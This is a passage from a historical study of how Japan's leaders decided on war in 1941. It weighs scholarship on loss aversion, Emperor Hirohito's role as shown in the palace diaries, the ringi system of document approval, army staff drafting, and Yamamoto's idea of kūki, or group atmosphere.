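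In an earlier study, *A Cognitive Analysis of Japan's 1941 Decision for War*, Levi and Tetlock (1980) tested whether the crisis had damaged the leaders' thinking. Research on other governments had found that officials reason more crudely as a crisis moves towards war, supposedly because of stress. Levi and Tetlock looked for this decline in translated statements by the main Japanese policy-makers. They scored the statements for integrative complexity, roughly how many sides of a question a speaker distinguishes and how well he connects them. They also drew cognitive maps, which are diagrams of the causes and effects a speaker asserts. They found only weak evidence that thinking had become simpler between the early and late parts of the 1941 crisis.

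That result favours the view that Japan's leaders gambled deliberately, since it gives little support to the idea that they went to war in a panic. But Levi and Tetlock also found that statements at the Liaison Conferences, where the leaders made policy, were significantly less complex than statements at the Imperial Conferences, where they sought approval for decisions they had already made. This difference may come from the sources. Ministers read prepared speeches to the emperor, while much of the record of the Liaison Conferences consists of notes by army officers, who could have simplified subtle arguments when writing them down.

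### The army as the gambler

Kobayashi objects that Levi and Whyte treated the conference as one decision-maker, although its members represented organisations with different interests. He also argues that statements from the last five months cannot be used to distinguish loss aversion from groupthink, in which members of a close group under stress suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. He thinks a general tendency to take risks when facing losses is not enough to explain so reckless a war, and that a historian has to show why a compromise felt like such an enormous loss.

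Kobayashi treats the army as the real decision-maker and follows its attachment to China over three decades. Its officers wanted Manchuria for raw materials and as a barrier against the Soviet Union. When Manchuria yielded less ore, coal and oil than they had hoped, they pushed into north China, and each disappointment led them to go further. By the end of 1940 the army had 49 divisions, with 27 in China and only 11 in Manchuria facing the Soviet Union, the enemy it feared most. Kobayashi also cites the army's anger at the United States, which had barred Japanese immigrants in 1924 and, in the army's view, refused Japan the rank it had earned.

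Kobayashi finds the clearest expression of this attitude in Tōjō's speech to the Imperial Conference of 5 November. Tōjō said that Japan had sent a million men to China, suffered more than a hundred thousand dead and wounded, borne four years of hardship and spent tens of billions of yen, and that all this had to bear fruit. None of it should have counted in a strict calculation, because no decision could recover the dead or the money. Kobayashi points out that defeat would have forced the army out of China anyway and added the losses of a second war.

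Kobayashi overstates his case when he concludes that the army could not have chosen withdrawal and, in his English abstract, calls the war "an inevitable decision". He places the choice at the arrival of the American note of 26 November in Tokyo and gives the army two options, complete withdrawal from China or war. But the leaders had resolved on war three weeks earlier, when they rejected a peaceful plan that did not require the army to leave China at all. Kobayashi also relies on Tōjō's affidavit at the Tokyo Trial for his view that the note's demand for withdrawal covered Manchuria, although Tōgō had been unsure of this at the time of the note.

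The army was less united than Kobayashi's method requires, as his own history shows. In 1937 Ishiwara Kanji opposed widening the war in China, but Mutō Akira, his subordinate and head of the operations section, favoured it. In 1938 the general staff planned to reduce its forces in China gradually if the war had not ended by 1940, so that it could rebuild against the Soviet Union. Field commanders objected, and the staff gave way and kept attacking. The men formally in charge had seen that the war was a poor use of the army's resources, but they could not make their subordinates stop.

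### Who could write off a loss

Coders can find the same way of describing losses in a cabinet that is choosing a war and among officials who believe that someone else has already chosen it, so the pattern does not establish that a group had authority over the decision. That depends on the members' powers and the options before them. The debate of 1 November is better evidence on this question than any correlation. The forecasts show that the men who took part knew much of what they were risking.

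Divided authority may still help to explain why the leaders counted from 100 rather than 36. Counting from the lower figure required someone to accept the loss on behalf of the whole state. The foreign minister could propose concessions in China, but the army controlled the territory. In cabinet on 14 October, Tōjō called the withdrawal of troops the heart of the matter, and Konoe could not overrule him. The navy also had its ships and materials to protect. If each service could block the surrender of what it held, the state's reference point was bound to include everything either service had won, and the state could choose badly even if each leader calculated sensibly.

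Makino and the historian Inoue Toshikazu both link a lack of leadership to risky choices. Tsuneki Kentarō (2019), introducing a symposium on their books at Senshu University, writes that they ask how a split chain of command made leaders readily choose high-risk options such as the advance to the south. He takes their work to imply that democracies could make similar choices, and that preventing this depends on creating someone able to lead.

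Japan's attachment to China does not by itself point to divided authority. In the experiments behind prospect theory, individuals with sole charge of their choices still took risks to avoid certain losses, and a dictator can cling to past conquests as stubbornly as a committee can. The 1938 episode is stronger evidence of divided authority, because the general staff had been ready to accept a loss and the field commanders prevented it.

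Loss aversion also does not easily explain the behavior of Tōgō and Kaya. When they argued against war, the embargo was already three months old and peace offered only the decline that frightened their colleagues. They had much the same forecasts as the others and apparently did not find the gamble attractive, yet they agreed to it within a day.

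## Palace diaries and the question of the emperor's decision

The Liaison Conference could not take Japan to war without Emperor Hirohito's approval, and he gave it. Maruyama compared him to a portable shrine that others carried. If Hirohito was making choices, Maruyama's theory fails at the top of the state.

### Bix's case for an active emperor

Herbert Bix, in *Hirohito and the Making of Modern Japan* (2000), makes the fullest case that the emperor helped to choose the war. In his account, Hirohito was the leading participant in a system that worked by consensus, and the war became possible when Hirohito and his palace advisers sided with the officers who wanted it. Bix said in an interview, *The Emperor, Modern Japan and the U.S.-Japan Relationship*, that he had known from the outset that Hirohito was not a dictator.

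Bix's evidence is mainly what the emperor asked and approved in the autumn of 1941. On 13 October Hirohito told Kido that there seemed little hope for the talks with Washington and that he might have to declare war. When Konoe resigned three days later, he and Tōjō both recommended Prince Higashikuni as the next premier. The emperor refused because he did not want to put the imperial house at risk, and appointed Tōjō instead. On 2 November he asked Tōjō how the government would justify the war, and told him to plan for ending it, perhaps with the pope's help. Two days later he sat through three and a half hours of a full meeting of the military councillors, which he had never done before. When Nagano told him the navy planned to strike on 8 December, he pointed out that this was a Monday.

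He also knew more than his ministers. Nagano went over the navy's war plan with him on 5 November with no minister present, and Bix dates a detailed briefing on Pearl Harbor to the 8th. *Tojo's Excuses Over Pearl Harbour* (Chronicle (Levin), 1948), a New Zealand press report, states that Tōjō told the Tokyo court he had learned of the coming attack only on 1 or 2 December. If that is true, the prime minister learned of it roughly three weeks after the emperor. Ministers and staff officers could each say that a matter was the other's responsibility, but the emperor could not, because both reported to him.

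Bix nevertheless keeps Maruyama's phrase and writes of "a classic system of irresponsibility centered on the imperial throne". His best example is the rescript that declared war. The emperor had the drafters add that the war was "far from our wishes", and he replaced a line about spreading the Imperial Way throughout the world with one about preserving the empire's glory. *Appendix No 8* to one of the Japanese Monographs records Tōjō's testimony that these changes were made to obey the emperor's wishes but "on the responsibility of the Cabinet". The ministers then countersigned the text.

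Bix uses "irresponsibility" to mean that Hirohito took part in decisions and the constitution protected him from answering for them. Maruyama made the stronger claim that nobody chose at all. Even if Bix is right about everything Hirohito did, the emperor meets only two of the three conditions for owning a decision, because no one could hold him to account.

### The duty to confirm

The emperor made the opposing case himself in the "Soliloquy", an account of his reign that he dictated to five aides in the spring of 1946. He claimed he had opposed the war until the last minute but, as a constitutional monarch, had to approve the Tōjō cabinet's decision. He traced this practice to 1929, when he rebuked Prime Minister Tanaka Giichi over the murder of a Manchurian warlord, and Tanaka resigned. He recalled deciding after that to approve whatever the cabinet brought him, even when he disagreed.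 He admitted two exceptions, the mutiny of 1936 and the surrender.

The historian Stephen Large largely accepted this in his 1991 biography. *Propaganda or Documentary*, an article on wartime and postwar films about Japan, summarises his view that Hirohito kept scrupulously to the ideal of a constitutional monarch as he and his advisers understood it, and with rare exceptions approved cabinet decisions as a formality. *Hirohito*, a critical review of Bix in Times Higher Education, likewise describes an emperor who used the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn, which the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot allowed a British monarch. He often interrogated ministers and generals but did not give them commands.

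This restraint was meant to keep the emperor from being held responsible for policy. If he vetoed a policy, he would have to answer for what happened next, and Itō had designed the constitution so that ministers would do that for him. The emperor's defenders can therefore accept that he asked nearly all the questions Bix quotes, while denying that asking them amounted to deciding.

### The audience of 5 September

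On the afternoon of 5 September 1941 Konoe brought the emperor the policy that the Imperial Conference was to adopt the next morning. Its first clause dealt with preparations for war, its second with diplomacy and its third with the October deadline. The emperor sent for the two chiefs of staff. Several accounts of the conversation survive, including one from the papers of Admiral Takagi Sōkichi, who collected political information for the navy, and one from Nagano, who talked about the meeting with former colleagues soon after the surrender.

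| Account | Origin | What the emperor objected to | How the matter ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugiyama Memo | Army file from the time | Diplomacy should come first, not run alongside preparations; could Japan be certain of winning? | He said loudly that he understood |
| Konoe's memoir | Written after Konoe left office | The draft put war before diplomacy; Sugiyama had misjudged China, and the Pacific was bigger | The chiefs agreed that diplomacy came first |
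| Takagi papers | Papers of an officer who was not present | Sugiyama had misjudged China; was he lying now? | Konoe offered to change the agenda, and the emperor saw no need |
| Nagano's recollection | Spoken after the surrender | Nagano remembered only his "unusually bad mood" | Nagano offered to swap the first two clauses, and the emperor declined |
| "Soliloquy" | Dictated in 1946 | The draft put war before diplomacy | He asked Konoe to change it, and Konoe said that was impossible |

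All five versions agree that the emperor was uneasy and that the draft went forward unchanged. They disagree about whether he wanted to change it and who stopped him. The later accounts also favor the men who gave them. Nagano, who had pressed for war, recalled that nobody had pressured the emperor. In the "Soliloquy", the emperor blamed Konoe, who had killed himself in December 1945 and could not dispute the account.

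Bix relies on the Takagi papers and on Nagano, and concludes that the emperor turned down a chance to stop or slow the countdown to war. He thinks it unimportant whether Konoe or Nagano made the offer, but the two offers were different. Nagano's offer to swap the first two clauses would have left the deadline in the third unchanged. Konoe's offer to change the agenda was open-ended, and by refusing it the emperor would have overruled his own premier's doubts. But the evidence for Konoe's offer is at best second-hand.

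The army's note deserves the most trust because staff officers had no reason to invent an imperial wish they disliked. It suggests that the emperor told the chiefs to put diplomacy first, accepted their promise to do so, and left the text unchanged. That promise could not postpone the October deadline.

### The poem of 6 September

Kido recorded the preparations for the next day's conference. Twenty minutes before it began, the emperor told him he meant to ask questions. Kido advised him to let Hara, the Privy Council president, ask them, and to close with a warning that everyone should work for the success of the negotiations.

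The emperor did speak at the end. By Bix's account, he complained that neither chief of staff had said a word. He then took a paper from his pocket and read a poem by his grandfather, the Meiji emperor, which asks why winds and waves rage in a world where all are brothers. The chiefs promised to give priority to diplomacy, and the emperor approved the policy unchanged.

Most people have taken the poem as a plea for peace. Bix points out that Meiji wrote it at the beginning of the war with Russia, and that a year later Meiji was writing poems to celebrate victory. Bix therefore thinks Hirohito was worried about losing and was warning the chiefs that they were not ready. The poem itself does not settle which reading is right. Konoe could take it as support for his talks, and the chiefs could take it as a demand for better plans, much as they had all found their own policies in the document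 under discussion.

Over the following days the emperor still treated war as avoidable. On 10 September he allowed Sugiyama to mobilise for the southern campaign, but asked him to confirm that he would stop if Konoe's talks with Roosevelt went well. By mid-October he sounded resigned to war. Konoe later complained to Tomita, his cabinet secretary, that the emperor had agreed with him that war was a mistake, but told him the next day not to worry so much, and leaned further towards war each time they met. Konoe had his own failure to explain, but other evidence from the palace supports his account that the emperor was moving towards war.

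### What the palace sources are worth

Kido's diary was the first of the palace diaries known to historians. He turned it over to the prosecution after his arrest, according to the Otago Daily Times' *War for Japan* (1947). He wrote it as events happened and spoke with the emperor constantly, so it is strong evidence of dates and of who met whom. But Kido also coached the emperor before the September conference and pushed for Tōjō's appointment in October, so his entries on the emperor's wishes also justify his own advice.

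The "Soliloquy" has the same weakness as the courtroom testimony. The emperor dictated it in bed with a cold, answering questions his aides had prepared with suggestions from General MacArthur's military secretary. Inada Shūichi, who took down his words, noted that they needed the account quickly because some people were questioning the emperor's responsibility in connection with the war crimes trials. An English summary went further and described the emperor as "virtually a prisoner and powerless". The Japanese text came out at the end of 1990, the year after he died, and the summary in 1997. Wakabayashi counts twenty-four sections in the Japanese text, four of them on policy towards China before December 1941. The emperor was far more guarded in public. When a reporter asked him in 1975 about responsibility for the war, he replied that he could not comment on "that figure of speech" because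 he had never done research in literature.

In 2014 the Imperial Household Agency released its official annals of the emperor's reign in 61 volumes. McNeill interviewed the journalist Kitano Ryūichi, who has written a book on the records of the emperor's aides, in *The Showa Emperor repeatedly advocated for the necessity of rearmament* (2025). Kitano said the compilers used about 3,000 documents, some forty of them previously unknown, but usually summarised the emperor's remarks instead of quoting them. The historian Yamada Akira accuses the compilers of glossing over anything that did not fit the story of a peace-loving monarch, including the emperor's part in the decision for war and in directing operations. Bix, writing for the History News Network, objected that the compilers had started by assuming that the emperor was a non-political constitutional monarch.

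The annals helped with the question of 1941 mainly by drawing attention to the diary of Admiral Hyakutake Saburō, grand chamberlain from 1936 to 1944. The historian Hotta, who criticised the annals in a Project Syndicate column, singled it out among their new sources. Hyakutake's family deposited the diary at the University of Tokyo, which opened it to readers in 2021. Legion Magazine's *Hirohito backed U.S. war months before Pearl Harbor attack, says aide's diary* reports that about two months before the attack, the emperor thought war inevitable and was preparing for it. According to a press report reproduced in *What did Emperor Showa know and when did he know it?* (2021), ministers sometimes worried that he was getting ahead of them. Ryall, writing in the South China Morning Post, cites historians who think he wavered.

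Hyakutake's diary matters because it supports Kido's. Both men were at court and recorded the emperor's change of mood in October at the time. Their accounts are hard to reconcile with the emperor's claim that he opposed the war until the very end. But Hyakutake managed the household and took no part in the policy conferences, and the emperor may have been preparing for a war he thought inevitable without having chosen it.

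Tajima Michiji, who ran the imperial household from 1948 to 1953, kept notes of his audiences with the emperor. The broadcaster NHK released extracts in 2019, and *Emperor Hirohito's post-surrender reflections*, an article introducing them, lists the emperor's own responsibility and the failings of Konoe and Tōjō among the subjects he discussed. In Kitano's account, the emperor told Tajima that abdicating would be the easy way to take responsibility, and that he felt morally bound to stay and rebuild the country. Tajima replied that people talked of abdication because no one else who had held authority before or during the war was still in place. These conversations took place years after the war and reveal little about what the emperor wanted in 1941, but they show that he did not think the constitution had freed him of all responsibility.

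Kitano concludes that the emperor was not a pawn and that he actively led the war in some periods but not in others. He adopts the writer Hosaka Masayasu's view that Hirohito cared above all about preserving the imperial line and was neither a warmonger nor a pacifist. On this reading, Hirohito disliked the idea of going to war in 1941 but gave way when the military persuaded him that the throne would not survive without war. This explains the change in October better than the view that he consistently opposed war or consistently wanted it.

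### Tōjō on the emperor's will

Tōjō gave the Tokyo court two accounts of the emperor's wishes. He gave the first on 31 December 1947, when Logan, Kido's lawyer, asked him whether Kido had ever acted against the emperor's desire for peace. Tōjō answered that no Japanese subject would go against the emperor's will, least of all a high official. He meant to help Kido, but because Tōjō had led Japan into the war, his answer implied that the emperor had wanted it.

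Tōjō corrected himself on 6 January 1948, while the chief prosecutor, Joseph Keenan, was cross-examining him. The Chronicle (Levin) reported that he now said the war might have been against the emperor's will, and that the emperor's love of peace had not changed even after the fighting began. Both men had reasons to want this answer, since the Allies had already decided not to charge the emperor and Tōjō had been shielding him throughout. In a statement that Time magazine quoted, Tōjō said the emperor had listened to the first war plans without saying a word, and took responsibility for the defeat himself.

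Neither answer is good evidence of what the emperor wanted. A memo that Yuzawa Michio, the vice-minister of home affairs, wrote on the eve of the attack is more useful because he did not write it for a court. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *New memo reveals Japanese leaders' thoughts on eve of Pearl Harbor*, Tōjō told Yuzawa that if the emperor had felt any regret over the negotiations, "he would have looked somewhat grim". The emperor had not looked grim, so Tōjō was "completely relieved". The prime minister cared a great deal about the emperor's will, but he was still judging it from the emperor's face. Maruyama described ministers serving the throne by guessing what it wanted, as Tōjō did here.

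### August 1945 and November 1941

On 9 August 1945, after the second atomic bomb and the Soviet attack, the six members of the Supreme Council split evenly over the terms of surrender. The prime minister, Admiral Suzuki Kantarō, took the dispute to the emperor that night and asked him to settle it. Hirohito chose to accept the Allied terms on the single condition that the throne keep its position, and he intervened again on 14 August. Some officers seized the palace grounds that night to prevent the surrender, but their commanders obeyed the emperor and the revolt failed.

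Hirohito's critics reason that if he could end the war, he could have prevented it. Kawamura's 2015 book *Emperor Hirohito and the Pacific War* instead asks how an emperor who could not prevent the war was able to play a critical role in ending it, as Seraphim (2017) explains in *Noriko Kawamura. Emperor Hirohito and the Pacific War*. According to Washington State University's *Faculty spotlight*, she portrays him as a conflicted man, by no means a pacifist, who struggled with undefined powers and with subordinates who had irreconcilable aims.

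Procedure explains much of the difference between the emperor's role in 1941 and his role in 1945. In 1941 his advisers brought him papers they had all agreed to, but in 1945 the premier told him they were split and asked him to decide. The army was also undefeated in 1941, whereas by August 1945 it had lost the war. The mutiny of 1936 gave some basis to the emperor's claim in the "Soliloquy" that he had feared an uprising in 1941.

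But deadlock was not the only thing that could influence the emperor's decisions. Willamette University's *Bix on the Monolgues and Hirohito's War Responsibility* quotes Bix's account of February 1945, when Konoe urged the emperor to end the war but the emperor preferred to wait for a decisive battle. He could also act against settled advice. In October 1941 he had Tōjō reopen a policy that his advisers had unanimously approved and he had sanctioned. A year later he pressed the army to send aircraft to help the navy in the Solomons. Senior and middle-ranking officers had opposed this change, but the day after the emperor's second request, Sugiyama reported that the army would deploy the aircraft.

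The emperor could therefore delay a decision, choose who would make it and change how the services carried it out. Nobody knows whether he could have forbidden the war, because he never tried. His best chance to forbid it came with the instruction of October 1941, but Bix notes that he told Tōjō to reconsider, not to avoid war.

The emperor had another opportunity at the end of November. On the 29th, by Bix's count, only three of the eight former premiers urged war, and most of the others preferred to endure American pressure. The next day his brother Prince Takamatsu, a naval officer, came to the palace and told him that the navy was not certain of victory and wanted to avoid war if it could. Kido advised the emperor that he could not go back once he gave his sanction, and that he should make absolutely sure if he had the slightest doubt. The emperor sent for Nagano and Shimada, the navy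 minister, who assured him that the operation would succeed. The conference went ahead the next day.

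## Studies of the ringi system of document approval

Men several ranks below the ministers wrote the policy papers that reached the emperor in 1941. Japanese offices had a standard procedure for sending papers upwards, called ringi. The political scientist Tsuji Kiyoaki blamed it for scattering responsibility, much as Maruyama had described. The word means something like respectfully asking for an opinion, according to Tanaka Mamoru's *りん議制の再検討*.

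### How a paper collects its seals

A junior official drafts a proposal and stamps it with his personal seal, which serves as a signature in Japan. His section chief adds a seal, and the paper then goes to each of the other sections concerned in turn. The bureau chief seals it next, and the head of the organisation seals it last. The proposal becomes a decision only with the head's approval, and the process doesn't require a meeting.

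Suppose a ministry cuts the fuel ration by a fifth to save oil, and five officials stamp their seals on the document. A month later, the fishing boats are stuck in port and a coastal town is short of food.

| Seal | What he did | What he can say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Junior official | Calculated the saving and wrote the draft | He had no power to decide anything |
| Head of the fuel section | Checked the figures | The figures were right, and other sections had yet to look at the effects |
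| Head of the transport section | Made sure that buses and lorries could still run | Boats were somebody else's business |
| Bureau chief | Saw three seals and added his own | The sections that knew the subject had agreed |
| Minister | Approved the order | His officials had all recommended it |

All five may be telling the truth. The transport official is using the limits of his jurisdiction as an excuse, and the two men above him treated the agreement below them as settled. But the minister can still be held accountable for the decision, because he had the legal authority to refuse the order and he approved it. Ringi doesn't change who holds legal authority, but the man who holds it may know less about the order than anyone else who sealed it.

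The minister in the example also sees only one plan, and might never learn that his clerk had thought of exempting the boats. In *日本式意思決定プロセス*, Ogasawara, a vice-governor of Hyōgo prefecture, contrasted his office with the textbook account, in which a decision-maker chooses between alternatives. In his prefecture, the official in charge submitted the plan he thought best, and others checked and amended it on its way up.

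### The talks before the paper

A sensible clerk would consult the other sections before circulating a document. The Japanese call this nemawashi, a gardening term for digging around a tree's roots before moving it. Someone in the transport section might mention the boats, and the clerk would exempt them. When officials later put their seals on the document, they would be recording an agreement they had already reached.

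In *Japan's Administrative Elite*, Koh found the same habit throughout the postwar government. Ministries prepared so thoroughly that the governing party's policy divisions approved nine out of ten proposals unchanged. The conference of administrative vice-ministers, the top career officials, was reputed to be where decisions were really made, but it usually lasted less than an hour. For minor matters, officials took a paper to each cabinet minister to sign instead of holding a meeting.

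Nemawashi makes it harder for anyone to claim ignorance, because each official has had a private chance to object. But private conversations leave little record. An investigator looking into the fuel order would find five seals but could not tell from them who had raised the problem, resisted, or given way.

### Tsuji's criticism

Tsuji, a leading authority on Japanese bureaucracy, set out his case for English readers in *Decision-Making in the Japanese Government* (1968). He thought three features made ringi distinctive. The drafter had no authority to decide, the officials concerned reviewed the document separately, and the head, who alone could approve it, customarily ratified whatever reached him. Tsuji accepted that the procedure had the advantages of leaving a record and giving many people a part in the decision, which made them more willing to carry it out.

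His first complaint, as Koh summarises it, was that the system was slow. A paper could sit on an official's desk because he was away or careless, or because he disliked it and stalling was easier than proposing a change.

Tsuji also thought that neither the minister nor the officials below him felt much responsibility for decisions. The officials saw themselves as preparing for a decision that someone else would make. The minister usually stamped the paper because he had neither the expertise nor an independent staff to judge it. This claim about how people felt is close to Maruyama's, but Tsuji explained the feeling by office routine, without invoking the emperor.

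Finally, Tsuji argued that ringi stifled leadership. A minister with an idea had to send it down to the lowest level and wait for it to come back up. His example was Kobayashi Ichizō, a businessman who became minister of commerce and industry in Konoe's second cabinet. Kobayashi tried to make changes without going through the usual channels. This alienated his officials, including his vice-minister, the future prime minister Kishi Nobusuke, and he had to resign.

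The case proves less than Tsuji wanted, because officials can wreck an outsider's plans under almost any system of document approval, and a vice-minister as formidable as Kishi did not need a circulating document to do it.

Tsuji traced ringi to private firms of the Meiji era (1868–1912), from which other organisations copied it. Konishi, in *日本におけるセクショナリズムと稟議制の源流*, uses examples from several Tokugawa offices to argue that ringi and rivalry between departments already existed in that earlier period. If Konishi is right, officials were using ringi long before the constitution of 1889 and presumably continued to under the genrō. Ringi alone would then not adequately explain why responsibility was clearer in 1904 than in 1941.

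### Replies from the ministries

Officials who had worked with ringi thought Tsuji took the documents too seriously. Ojimi Yoshihisa, a former administrative vice-minister of international trade and industry, described the ringi document as "part of office equipment along with pencils and paper". Koh quotes him as saying that on important matters, officials decided first and wrote the document afterwards. The sociologist Ezra Vogel, who edited the proceedings of a 1973 conference as *Modern Japanese Organization and Decision-Making* (1985), concluded that the system was often "ato ringi", or ringi after the fact, in which leaders made the main decisions and had their juniors draft documents to match.

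The political scientist Yung H. Park interviewed nearly two hundred former officials, politicians and others, and called it a myth that ringi let subordinates tyrannise their superiors. One interviewee, Kobayashi Yukio, a former administrative vice-minister of education, explained that a section wrote its paper only after consulting the bureau director, who could tell it what to change. The director then sought the approval of the vice-minister and the minister. So the lowest seal on a paper shows who drafted it, but the idea may have come from someone else.

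Ojimi and Kobayashi Yukio had both reached the top of their ministries, and men in that position seldom say that their juniors ran the ministry. Ojimi even claimed that subordinates never acted against their superiors' intentions. That is hard to believe of any large organisation, and the subordinates of Japanese war ministers in the 1930s did act against their superiors' intentions.

Inoue Seiichi's reply of 1981 was more systematic. According to Sawada (2015), in *自治体組織の意思決定モデルに関する一考察*, Inoue argued that Tsuji had got facts about the process wrong, and classified the methods that ministries actually used. Ōmori Wataru built on this work in 1985 and stressed nemawashi. In 1999 Shiroyama Hideaki and his colleagues divided policy-making in the ministries into four stages: someone identifies a problem, others inside and outside the ministry react, the ministry approves a policy, and officials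 carry it out and evaluate it. The seals belong to the third stage, approval. Shiroyama's group also found that ministries differed in how actively they looked for new policies and how regularly their central secretariats controlled them, so no single description fits them all.

Sawada thinks Tsuji's account was so neat that later scholars treated the subject as exhausted. *稟議制論と文書管理* (2013), an article from Gunma University, calls Tsuji's and Inoue's works "snapshot studies" and finds a discontinuity between them.

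Ringi may have changed between the periods that Tsuji and his critics describe. Itō Yōhei's *行政改革と稟議制の変容* finds that until the early postwar years, ringi depended on the personal skill of veteran junior officials, whose influence the reformers wanted to curb. In the 1950s and 1960s, ministries delegated powers of approval and wrote rules for using them. Tsuji's account of powerful drafters may therefore fit the 1940s better than his critics allow, since their best witnesses describe a later and more orderly system.

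### The officers who wrote the war policies

*Who Moved Down to Pearl Harbor?* (Hatano 2012) follows two army offices through 1940 and 1941. The Operations Division of the army general staff, under Tanaka Shin'ichi from October 1940, planned campaigns. The Military Affairs Bureau of the War Ministry, under Mutō Akira, handled policy and dealt with the navy and the civilian ministries. Both men were generals, but Tanaka served under the chief of staff and Mutō under the war minister. Unlike the field officers who had started fighting without orders, they worked through papers that needed their superiors' approval.

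The two offices had different aims. Tanaka had concluded that Japan could not settle the war in China alone, and hoped to settle it by fighting wider wars alongside Germany against the Soviet Union and the British Empire. Mutō was interested in American mediation. In the winter of 1940–41 he became involved in unofficial contacts with Washington, and later sent Colonel Iwakuro there to help.

Ishii Akiho, an officer in Mutō's bureau, helped draft the policy of 2 July 1941. He wrote in a 1949 memoir that its purpose was to stop Japan from rushing to attack the Soviet Union. The drafters emphasised the advance south to hold back Tanaka's division and the foreign minister, Matsuoka. Out of respect for the navy's draft, they kept the words about war with Britain and the United States, which Ishii took to be an excuse for a bigger fleet. Hatano concludes that sending troops to southern Indochina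 had by then become a domestic issue for the drafters, who gave little thought to how the British and Americans would react.

Ishii recalled another phrase, which committed Japan to fight if its existence were threatened, as mere encouragement. Within a month the Americans had cut off Japan's oil, which apparently met the condition in the text, yet Ishii's colleagues hesitated for weeks over whether this meant war. Ishii was writing after the defeat and had reason to play down warlike language he had helped to draft, but his colleagues' hesitation supports his account.

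A navy committee had drafted the September policy by 3 August, and the navy gave the draft to the army on the 16th. Under it, Japan would prepare for war while negotiating until the middle of October, and fight if diplomacy had failed by then. Tanaka objected strongly. The navy could prepare without deciding to fight, but he said the army could not mobilise fully until the nation had resolved on war. He demanded that the draft include a "prompt determination". Mutō and the head of the Naval Affairs Bureau, Oka Takazumi, still hoped for a settlement and argued with him about this demand for much of August. The final wording, "under the resolve to risk a war", was probably a compromise between them.

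On 3 August Konoe wrote to Arita Hachirō, a former foreign minister, that middle-ranking officers in both services were obstructing his efforts with Washington and that "the problem is their control". Hatano supposes that Konoe wanted to meet Roosevelt partly to bypass them, and Ishii later called the idea a good strategy for that reason. But blaming these officers was convenient for Konoe, because he was replying to Arita's criticism of the move into southern Indochina, which his own cabinet had approved.

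### When superiors overruled the drafters

Superiors could control these officers when they chose to. Tanaka opposed the meeting with Roosevelt because he feared that Konoe would concede too much. He gave in after Tōjō and Mutō warned him that if the army refused, Konoe would resign and the army would bear a heavy responsibility.

Kido recommended Tōjō as premier in October because he thought only Tōjō could control the army's middle ranks. Tōjō soon gave the Liaison Conference a draft that continued the talks until the end of November, and officers in the Operations Division called him a traitor. The foreign minister, Tōgō, proposed Plan B, a limited truce with the United States. Army staff leaders tried to remove its offer to withdraw from southern Indochina, but Tōgō said he could not conduct diplomacy without it. They backed down because they feared that he would resign and that the next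 cabinet might avoid war.

Tanaka's officers did not welcome these concessions. They worried that the Americans might accept Plan B, and according to the army's war diary they regarded the American note of 26 November as a stroke of luck. They wanted war but had to wait for their superiors and the Americans to give up on the talks.

### Ringi or ordinary staff work

Hatano does not mention ringi, but the July policy was produced in a similar way. Men without the authority to decide on war wrote the text, revised it to satisfy each office concerned, and passed it up to those who had it. The drafters knew that some phrases served only to restrain a rival or help the navy's budget. A minister reading the finished paper might not know this, and a later reader would not.

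The Imperial Conference of 6 September 1941, however, met only three weeks after the navy delivered its draft, so slowness was not the problem that year. The drafters also argued with one another directly instead of waiting for a paper to reach their desks. In November the Liaison Conference compared three plans, one of them peaceful, whereas a ringi paper presents only one plan.

Much of the rest was ordinary staff work. Every modern army has officers who write papers for their superiors to sign, because no general can work out shipping and mobilisation timetables alone. Tanaka was doing his job when he warned that the army needed an early decision.

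The last official to seal a ringi document has the final power to reject it. Konoe had no such power over Tanaka, and even Tōjō had to persuade him. This difficulty came from the independence of the supreme command and would have existed without the ringi system.

Drafting did influence what the ministers argued about. In September Ishii wrote the army's terms for peace with China, which would have kept Japanese troops there. He thought accepting the American programme would waste everything Japan had done on the mainland since 1931. Hatano shows that Mutō's bureau gave way to the Foreign Ministry over the alliance with Germany but not over the troops, and the government put Ishii's terms into its proposal of 25 September. Three weeks later, the stationing of troops was the point on which Tōjō refused to yield to Konoe. But once Tōjō was premier, he and Mutō took the lead in relaxing the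 same terms in late October, so he could have relaxed them earlier for Konoe.

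## Kūki, the pressure of atmosphere, in essays and experiments

The essayist Yamamoto Shichihei used kūki, literally "air", to explain why a man with every right to object at a meeting keeps quiet, which office procedure does not explain. By kūki he meant the felt pressure of a group's mood, which members obey without being ordered to. Yamamoto, a publisher who had served as an artillery officer in the Philippines, made the idea famous with his book *A Study of Kūki* (1977). On his account, the doubters of 1941 gave way to the mood of the room, regardless of what their offices allowed them to say.

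### How a mood comes to bind a group

Yamamoto begins with a visit from the editor of an education magazine, who wanted his opinion on moral education. Emura Hirofumi (2016), in *「空気」に関する論考*, quotes the exchange. The editor granted that Yamamoto's suggestions might be right in theory but said the air in his office made it impossible to raise them. Yamamoto concluded that the man accepted or dropped ideas depending on whether they fitted the air, wherever the argument led. A group could treat anyone who resisted as a heretic, guilty of what Yamamoto called the crime of defying the air.

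Yamamoto traced this power to a habit of treating things as good or evil in themselves. For example, a man showed reporters a bar of cadmium, a metal then notorious for poisoning a river valley. When they recoiled, he licked it to show that it was harmless to touch. The reporters knew that poisoning depends on the dose, but they reacted to the metal itself. Yamamoto thought that people first attribute good or evil to an object or a cause and then forget that they did so. After that, figures about risks and quantities do little to persuade them, and anyone who cites such figures seems disloyal.

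"Pouring water" is the ordinary Japanese phrase for spoiling an enthusiasm. Yamamoto used it for a remark that names an obvious obstacle. For example, friends talk themselves into starting a publishing venture, but the mood collapses when one of them mentions that they have no money. He did not consider this a reliable cure, because the everyday common sense behind such remarks also produces the habits from which the next mood grows.

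Explanations based on kūki can become circular, because a writer can always infer the kūki from the fact that people went along. In *世論と空気*, the communication scholar Itō Yōichi (2013) defines it more strictly, as an atmosphere that presses people to do something or refrain from it, and whose content they have to infer because nobody has put it into words. In his example, if the leaders of a farmers' cooperative have announced a policy on farm imports, members who fall into line are obeying ordinary group pressure. If the talk turns to nuclear power, on which the cooperative has no policy, members respond to kūki instead, guessing what the leaders want and what most others think, and adjusting to that.

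### The last sortie of the Yamato

Yamamoto's main example is the battleship Yamato, the largest ever built. American troops landed on Okinawa on 1 April 1945. *The Attack on the Yamato Group, 7 April 1945* (1945), a United States Strategic Bombing Survey interview with a surviving staff officer, describes the force sent to attack them. The Yamato, a light cruiser and eight destroyers left the Inland Sea on 6 April, intending to pass south of Kyushu and approach Okinawa from the northwest. Nearly four hundred American carrier aircraft attacked the next day and sank the Yamato, the cruiser and four of the destroyers well short of the island. About four thousand Japanese sailors died.

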